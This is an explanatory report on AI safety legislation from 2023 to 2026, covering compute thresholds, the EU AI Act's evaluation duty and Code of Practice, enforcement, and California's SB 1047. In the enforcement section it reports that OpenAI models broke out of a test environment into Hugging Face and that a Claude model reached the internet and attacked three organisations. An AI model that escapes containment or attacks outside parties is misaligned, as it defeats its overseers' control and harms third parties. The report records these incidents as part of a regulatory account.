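# What Became of AI Safety Bills, 2023 to 2026: Testing, Disclosure, Audits, Licensing and Liability

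## The kinds of AI safety rule and the ways a bill can fail

AI safety bills are proposed laws meant to keep the most capable artificial intelligence systems from causing death or damage on a very large scale. Legislators in the European Union, the US Congress and several US states introduced many between 2023 and 2026. The bills differ mainly in what they require of the companies that build these systems. Some would require companies to publish their safety practices, some would make them pay for the damage their systems cause, and a few would ban them from building certain systems. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws.

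The harm in question is usually called catastrophic risk, and the American bills define it with numerical thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of SB 53, California's disclosure law, which sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Most everyday complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software, fall outside the definition.

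### Deciding which models a law covers

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad body of data and can serve many different tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition is sensible for researchers but awkward in a statute, because a company cannot tell before it trains a model how the model will rank.

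Legislators therefore look for a number to stand in for capability, and most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. According to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, compute correlates strongly with capability within a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Training the largest models also costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small companies.

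The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. When *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) appeared, the best models fell between the two figures, so the EU threshold covered models that already existed, while the higher one, then used in a US executive order, would cover only the next generation. As training compute grows, a fixed threshold will eventually cover models that nobody regards as advanced. Sexton, drawing on counts by the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had crossed the EU threshold by June 2025, and cites a projection that 239 will be above the American one by 2030.

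The EU's system is easier to adjust than California's. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, crossing the line creates only a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the line and move the line itself. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

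A harder problem is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models gain ability by computing for longer when a user asks a question, and Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the existing thresholds ignore that computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the training total should include failed runs or the computing that produces artificial training data. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't settle either question.

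Their alternative is to regulate companies by how much they spend each year on AI research or computing. Some bills have moved partway there. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, added a training cost of $100 million to its compute test, and SB 53 keeps its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to verify, but a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing yet would escape them. All of these numbers are best understood as a way to decide whom to look at. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute can identify models that need scrutiny but should not settle whether a model is safe enough.

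### What a test can show

The scrutiny is usually a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For biological weapons, the obvious test is to give novices a laboratory task and see whether AI helps them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one such trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet only, and gave them tasks that model the steps of building a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. But so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chances; the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from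 0.24 to 2.62. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, those with AI did better at one step, growing cells (80% against 63%).

A regulator could read that result as reassurance or as an early warning. It also concerns novices using models from mid-2025, which are now far out of date. People with some university biology may gain more from AI because they ask better questions, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), and software that lets a model plan and use tools can make it more capable.

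Developers judge such evidence against thresholds they set themselves. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, the company's lower threshold. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, the higher threshold. The company limited direct access to vetted users and released a general-use counterpart, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, pointed out how much the judgement depended on labour-intensive studies with human participants.

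Weaker tests are fairly common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its developer's small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus but did no laboratory work. The report says the results were not statistically significant and notes an outlier, yet concludes from the trial that neither of the two models materially helped novices. A small study that finds no effect is poor evidence that there is none, but a law that only required developers to test their models would accept it.

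### Seven instruments, from disclosure to bans

The kinds of rule below run roughly from least to most demanding, though a severe liability rule could cost a company more than a lenient licence.

A disclosure law requires a developer to publish a document, called a frontier AI framework, that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. The developer sets its own standard. If that standard is too low, the people who get hurt bear the loss. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency "in itself does not guarantee accountability or redress".

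A testing duty requires the developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Stronger versions also require it to add safeguards or withhold the model if the results are bad. The AI Act imposes such a duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that skips the tests risks a fine, but if it tests properly and the tests miss the danger, the public again bears the loss.

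In an independent audit, an outside body checks the developer's work. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone is not enough, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so auditors need deep access to private information. A narrow audit checks whether the developer follows its own framework, while a broad one checks whether the risk itself is under control. Under some bills, the government would license or designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An auditor that misses a hazard may lose its reputation or accreditation, but the victims still bear the loss. An auditor paid by the developer it checks also has a reason to be lenient.

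Under a liability rule, the developer chooses its own precautions and pays if harm follows. If the rule is a duty of care, the injured party must show that the developer failed to take reasonable steps, whereas strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Either way, the cost of a misjudgement shifts to the developer and its insurers, though a catastrophe could cost more than they can pay.

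Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before it trains or releases a model, so the developer has to make the case that the model is safe. The regulator may be too cautious and delay a harmless model, which reduces the developer's sales, or too trusting and approve one that endangers the public.

A compute limit caps the amount of computing that anyone may use to train a model, whereas a compute threshold only triggers other duties. The cap applies regardless of the evidence about a particular model, so setting it too low can deprive developers and potential customers of a useful model, while setting it too high leaves the public at risk.

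A ban outlaws a class of systems or a line of research, for a set period or indefinitely. If the feared danger was never real, everyone who would have gained from the technology loses that benefit, including people who had no part in the decision.

Disclosure, testing and audit rules depend on measuring how dangerous a model is before it does harm, so they are only as good as trials like the ones above. Liability, licensing, compute limits and bans are structural measures that change who may develop AI, at what scale or at whose expense. A court can award damages based on harm that has already happened, and an inspector enforcing a compute cap needs a count of operations, which is far easier to get than a forecast of danger. Licensing and liability can still involve measurement, however. A licensing agency would have to judge models, probably with the same evaluations, and a court deciding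 whether a developer took reasonable care will ask what the developer tested.

Many bills mix several kinds of rule. SB 1047, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, combined safety and testing plans with a duty of reasonable care, and let the attorney general seek damages. New York's disclosure law, the RAISE Act, has a provision that resembles a licence. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must file information about itself and pay a share of the costs, but does not have to persuade anyone that the model is safe.

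### How a bill becomes law, or does not

In the EU, the Commission proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on a single text that Parliament and Council must approve. Negotiators can drop a provision in these talks without a public vote on it, and the Commission can withdraw a proposal that stalls.

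A bill in the US Congress goes first to a committee. Most bills never get a markup, the session in which committee members debate and amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The House and the Senate must then pass identical texts in floor votes, and opponents in the Senate can usually force the sponsors to find 60 votes out of 100. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. Any bill still pending when the two-year Congress ends lapses and must be reintroduced.

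State legislatures work in a similar way, with a governor in place of the president. In California and New York, two-thirds of each chamber can override a governor's veto. New York governors can also use a chapter amendment, signing a bill on condition that the legislature rewrites it in the next session. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, explains that the governor and the leaders of both chambers negotiate these changes in private and that their agreement has no legal force. The original bill is the law until the amendment passes, usually between January and March. The amendment may only correct a cross-reference, or it may remove most of the bill's substance without the bad publicity of a veto.

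Even after all this, federal law can override, or preempt, a state law. Congress can expressly bar the states from regulating a subject, and a federal act overrides a state law by implication when a company could not obey both. Congress can also bar state rules without setting a federal safety standard to replace them.

### Enacted, in force, enforced

A bill's fate is a matter of degree, and it helps to fix the stages.

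| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | Someone has written a text | No legislator sponsors it |
| Introduced | A legislator has filed it, or the Commission has proposed it | No committee takes it up |
| Passed by one chamber | One house has approved it | The other ignores or rewrites it |
| Enacted | It has cleared every vote and any signature it needs | Its duties start years later, or new legislation removes them |
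| In force | Its duties bind companies | The authority lacks the staff or the will to act |
| Enforced | A regulator or court has applied it to a company | The company wins on appeal |

The later stages can be far apart, as they are in Illinois. The governor signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, but as of December 2026 it binds nobody. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Those duties include the law's most distinctive requirement, an annual independent audit, which starts in January 2028 at the earliest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

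A bill can also be enacted after losing much of its content. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, subject to a chapter amendment that became law in March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article the governor had signed. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*, it brought the state "neatly into alignment with California". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several of the original provisions survived, though California's language replaced much of the text. Yet the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists the original bill as enacted, beside a summary that still includes the $100 million cost test from the discarded definition. Anyone using such a list to count passed and failed bills would count the original RAISE Act as a success.

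SB 1047 would be a failure by the same count, even though the governor requested the study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in the same month he vetoed the bill. A year later, the legislature cited the report's principles in the opening findings of SB 53.

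## The European Union's duty to evaluate general-purpose models

The AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for large-scale dangers and reduce any they find. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, did not require this. It was a product-safety law, similar to the EU's rules on toys or lifts. It sorted AI systems by use, banned a few uses and set conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use to sort by, since it can draft a contract, a poem or a computer virus. Such models entered the bill only after generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) had spread rapidly, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

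### The dispute of 2023

The national governments settled their position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left the detailed rules for general-purpose systems for the Commission to write later. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. It covered foundation models of every size and would have required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to test their models throughout development with the help of independent experts.

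In the autumn of 2023 Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for any foundation model, and Parliament's negotiators ended that day's meeting early. The three governments then circulated a joint paper favouring "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under their proposal, developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first.

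European developers had lobbied hard for this. The best known were Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. The companies argued that the law should regulate applications, because danger comes from what people do with a model. They also argued that fixed compliance costs burden a start-up more than they burden Google. Their governments worried about falling behind the United States and China.

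Supporters of the duty replied that a firm building a product on someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained it and cannot repair it, so rules for applications alone would burden the firms least able to carry them out. Both sides had a point, but about different dangers. A company that sells hiring software can do a good deal about bias in that software. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, that person may use the model directly rather than through another company's application, and the model's developer is the one in a position to test for that danger.

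The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Developers of all general-purpose models would have duties on documentation and copyright, but only developers of models with "systemic risk" would have to evaluate them. The three governments kept their codes, but companies would use them to show that they were meeting duties a regulator could enforce with fines. The governments also benefited from the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Outside estimates at the time put OpenAI's GPT-4 above the threshold but did not put any European model above it, so for the time being Mistral and Aleph Alpha avoided the evaluation duty they had opposed.

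France held out until 2 February 2024, when all 27 governments endorsed the text. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed members of Parliament who had listened to Mistral's pleas for a European champion. Parliament approved the Act in March by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### From a compute count to a fine

The duties fall on the provider, the company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. On 18 July 2025, the Commission adopted guidelines on who counts as a provider, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A general-purpose model is one trained with more than 10^23 operations and able to generate language, according to a Commission statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply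 tomorrow*. The presumption of systemic risk begins at 10^25 operations.

The Commission may also designate models below the compute threshold. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, and the estimated cost, time or energy of training. A Scientific Panel of independent experts can start the process with a "qualified alert", which needs a simple majority of its members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. This route lets the EU reach small models with unusual abilities, such as o1-mini, that a compute count misses, but only if somebody notices them.

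Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so notice can come during training. The provider may argue that the model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument.

Article 55 imposes four duties on the provider of an upper-tier model. The provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against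 theft and intrusion.

The Act defines systemic risk much more loosely than the American bills define catastrophic risk. Its definition covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, and it sets no threshold for deaths or dollar losses. The European Commission's published answers on the Act say that a model may also qualify through its significant impact on the EU's internal market. A provider therefore cannot avoid the duty to evaluate by showing that fewer than 50 people would die, but it has less idea in advance of which risks it must test for.

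Under the Act's text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider may show compliance by relying on an approved code of practice until a European technical standard exists. Following such a standard will create a legal presumption of compliance. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can use outside experts, and its access may extend to the source code. Detailed rules for these evaluations, covering how providers must give access and how the Commission picks its experts, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 93,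 the Commission can demand safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The maximum is €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover and €15 million for one with €100 million, which is 15% of the smaller company's turnover.

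A provider tests its own model, decides that the risk is acceptable and puts the model on the market without needing permission, which a licensing system would require. The Commission can object afterwards.

### What the Code of Practice turned "evaluate" into

Article 55 does not name any tests. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with comments from more than a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk.

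A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework that defines its risk tiers by what a model can do. It must then consider four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It gathers evidence on each risk using methods suited to that risk. The Code's examples include question sets, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and human uplift studies, which resemble the trial with 153 novices described above.

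The Code is stricter about the quality of tests than about their content. Evaluators must try to draw out everything the model can do, including with extra tools or fine-tuning, so that the results reflect what a determined attacker could achieve. They need enough time, computing power and access, including to versions of the model without its usual safeguards. These requirements address a common weakness in developers' testing, where a model may fail a dangerous task only because nobody tried very hard to make it succeed.

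The company then compares the results with its risk tiers and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to hold the model back or recall it. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some kinds of harm to health or property.

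Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip this step if they can show that the model is as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. After release, they must also give a suitable number of outside researchers free access for further tests. While good evaluators are scarce, the second exception could apply so often that the requirement for independent testing has little effect. Someone must also decide which evaluators are qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop the AI Office held on that problem.

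About two dozen companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after lobbying against the underlying duty. Signing had a practical advantage, because the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories kept to the Code, while other providers could expect more requests for information.

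Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second complaint has some merit, since the Act itself doesn't mention risk tiers or a duty to hire outside evaluators. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta still had to comply with Article 55, though it could do so by other means. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the testing commitments, and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright rules. The large Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

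### Why the duty survived the Digital Omnibus

The evaluation duty took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A month before the duty took effect, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed a large part of the Act. The amendments became law in 2026.

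The delay affected high-risk systems. The dates in the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* compare with the original timetable as follows.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
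| Rules for most high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

While the Omnibus was in negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the postponement did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Omnibus also left the threshold in Article 51 unchanged. In the official text, the European Commission marks every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 51 has no such mark.

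The Commission justified the delay for high-risk systems by the lack of finished technical standards, without which thousands of companies would not have known how to comply. General-purpose models were treated differently partly because their developers already had the Code. There were also few such developers, and most of the big ones had signed the Code, so a delay would have helped very few European firms.

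The duty survived in 2023 largely because it was part of a larger law. The Council decides by qualified majority, and blocking a text takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the population and might have found a fourth government to join them. But they would have had to block the whole AI Act over one chapter, losing months of bargaining between governments and Parliament over biometric surveillance, banned practices and high-risk systems, with an election approaching in June 2024. A separate bill on foundation models would have been much easier for the three governments to block.

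That last claim is a guess about something that did not happen, but the EU's attempts at liability law offer a rough comparison. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a stand-alone proposal, in 2025, whereas legislators added software to the Product Liability Directive, an existing general law, when they revised it. Bundling is also risky, because legislators can weaken any part of a large law each time they reopen it, and the Omnibus gave them that chance with Article 55.

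The content of the compromise also helped. A high threshold limited the number of opponents, and leaving the details to a code postponed the hardest arguments until after the vote. The drawback is that the strictness of the duty depends heavily on what the Code says and how the Commission enforces it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty was binding from the start, but for the first year the Commission had no power to punish a breach. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, just as it faced the kind of event the power was meant for. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

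*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true, since the duty is to report an incident after it happens and Parliament doesn't receive the report.

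The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the supervisors "very cooperative" until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests addressed security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

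The Commission hardened its tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

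OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the questions included how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission has used the first of its powers, requesting information, but as of early December 2026 it has announced no recall or fine under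 these rules.

A formal case would face a serious legal obstacle because Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Several lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt when it broke the story. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

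The text gives the Commission some support, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions and the July incident involved Hugging Face, a real company. But that phrase refers to planned trials, and the incident was unplanned. Signatories to the Code agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development, but a voluntary code can't widen the law it interprets. The lawyers seem to have the better reading of the exemption taken alone. If they win, the EU's duty to evaluate will apply to models on sale but not to those still in the laboratory, where the damage began in July.

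### Who chooses the tests

Critics also argue that developers control much of their own evaluation, even for models on the market. Developers define the risk tiers, choose the evaluations, usually pick the outside evaluators, and write the report. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding obligations depend on the providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and training compute.

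Defenders of the arrangement answer that a test written into law would soon be as outdated as the biological trial described above. They add that developers know best how to bring out what their own models can do. On this view, the Code sets a standard of rigour and lets developers choose the method, and the Commission can check the result by running its own evaluation.

The first half of that reply is convincing. The second half depends on the Commission having the people and the access to run such checks, and here the evidence favours the critics. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a similar figure for everyone in the office who works on AI safety. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, the campaign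 group that co-signed the open letter, has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Access has also been slow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model. Most of that wait came before August, when the Commission gained the power to require access rather than only request it.

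The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for firms that build on the models, and it can call on the 60 experts of the Scientific Panel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who knows that an evaluation was superficial may be more useful to a small regulator than a second evaluation. But the reply to the critics depends on the Commission's power to test a model itself and contradict the developer, and in early December the Commission was still reading the companies' answers in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

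## California's SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047 would have covered models still in the laboratory, which the EU's duty to evaluate may not reach. The bill's first duties applied before a developer began training. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. An outline he had published the previous autumn already combined safety testing with liability for foreseeable harm, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

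### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to the governor, would have imposed duties only for models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The state's Government Operations Agency would have had to update the operations threshold by January 2027 and every year after that, but it could not have changed the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. The dollar threshold was therefore the more lasting protection for small companies. As computing gets cheaper, a start-up may be able to afford 10^26 operations, but a model that cost less than $100 million to train would still have been exempt.

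A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on additional data, took on the full duties of a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Anyone who fell short of either threshold had no duties, and the original developer generally remained answerable for the modified copy. But the bill's definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a version altered for a few thousand dollars seems to have counted as neither a modified copy nor the fine-tuner's responsibility. Such cheap alterations can strip out a model's safeguards, although the original developer's safety plan still had to address changes made to the model after training.

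The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill also covered other harms of similar gravity, and it did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

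### What developers would have had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have been required to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later modifications, and when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

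The bill also required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally beyond those three purposes. As in the EU, the developer judged the risk itself, although the attorney general could challenge that judgement in court.

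From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance with the bill every year. Because the bill included a duty to take reasonable care against critical harm, the auditor would almost certainly have had to judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough. The developer would also have had to file an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

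The bill gave a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft of a model, a critical failure of its controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The text did not limit this duty to models on the market. The bill also required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

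The whistleblower rules would have gone further than existing California law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts. Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers could have reported an unreasonably dangerous model to the state even if their company had broken no law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI and publicly accused it of recklessness, supported the bill partly for this reason. He told The Markup, in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), that the bill would have prevented or exposed a 2022 episode in which Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval.

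Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaching its safety duties. If a breach caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later breaches. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, far below the EU's maximum for a large company. Developers risked more from damages, which had no cap. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers, so weak testing would have weakened a developer's defence against liability.

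### The amendments of August 2024

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The version that went to the Assembly was stricter than the final one. It would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' certifications, set up accreditation for auditors and issue safety guidance. Executives would have had to sign the certifications under penalty of perjury.

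Anthropic made the most detailed request for changes. In a letter of 23 July to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood and argued for deterrence instead of detailed rules. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It expected a new state agency with no experience of building such models to do worse. It proposed that the state require developers to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but let them decide what the protocol contains. A developer should share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol contributed to it.

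Anthropic also explained why a developer should answer for what a criminal does with its product. Courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, because a laptop cannot detect what its owner is doing. An AI developer has a means of prevention that the manufacturer lacks, because it can train its model to refuse to help with an attack.

Wiener amended the bill when it passed the committee on 15 August. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The changes compare with Anthropic's requests as follows.

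| Anthropic's request | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but an existing agency inherited its main powers, and the board above it grew from five members to nine |
| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm | Partly granted: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but court orders did not require harm |
| Drop the references to perjury | Granted |
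| Count the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Granted |
| Set a cost threshold for fine-tuning | Granted, at $10 million |
| Drop the rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Granted |
| Drop the customer checks by cloud companies | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Mostly refused |
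| Remove the catch-all category of harm | Refused |

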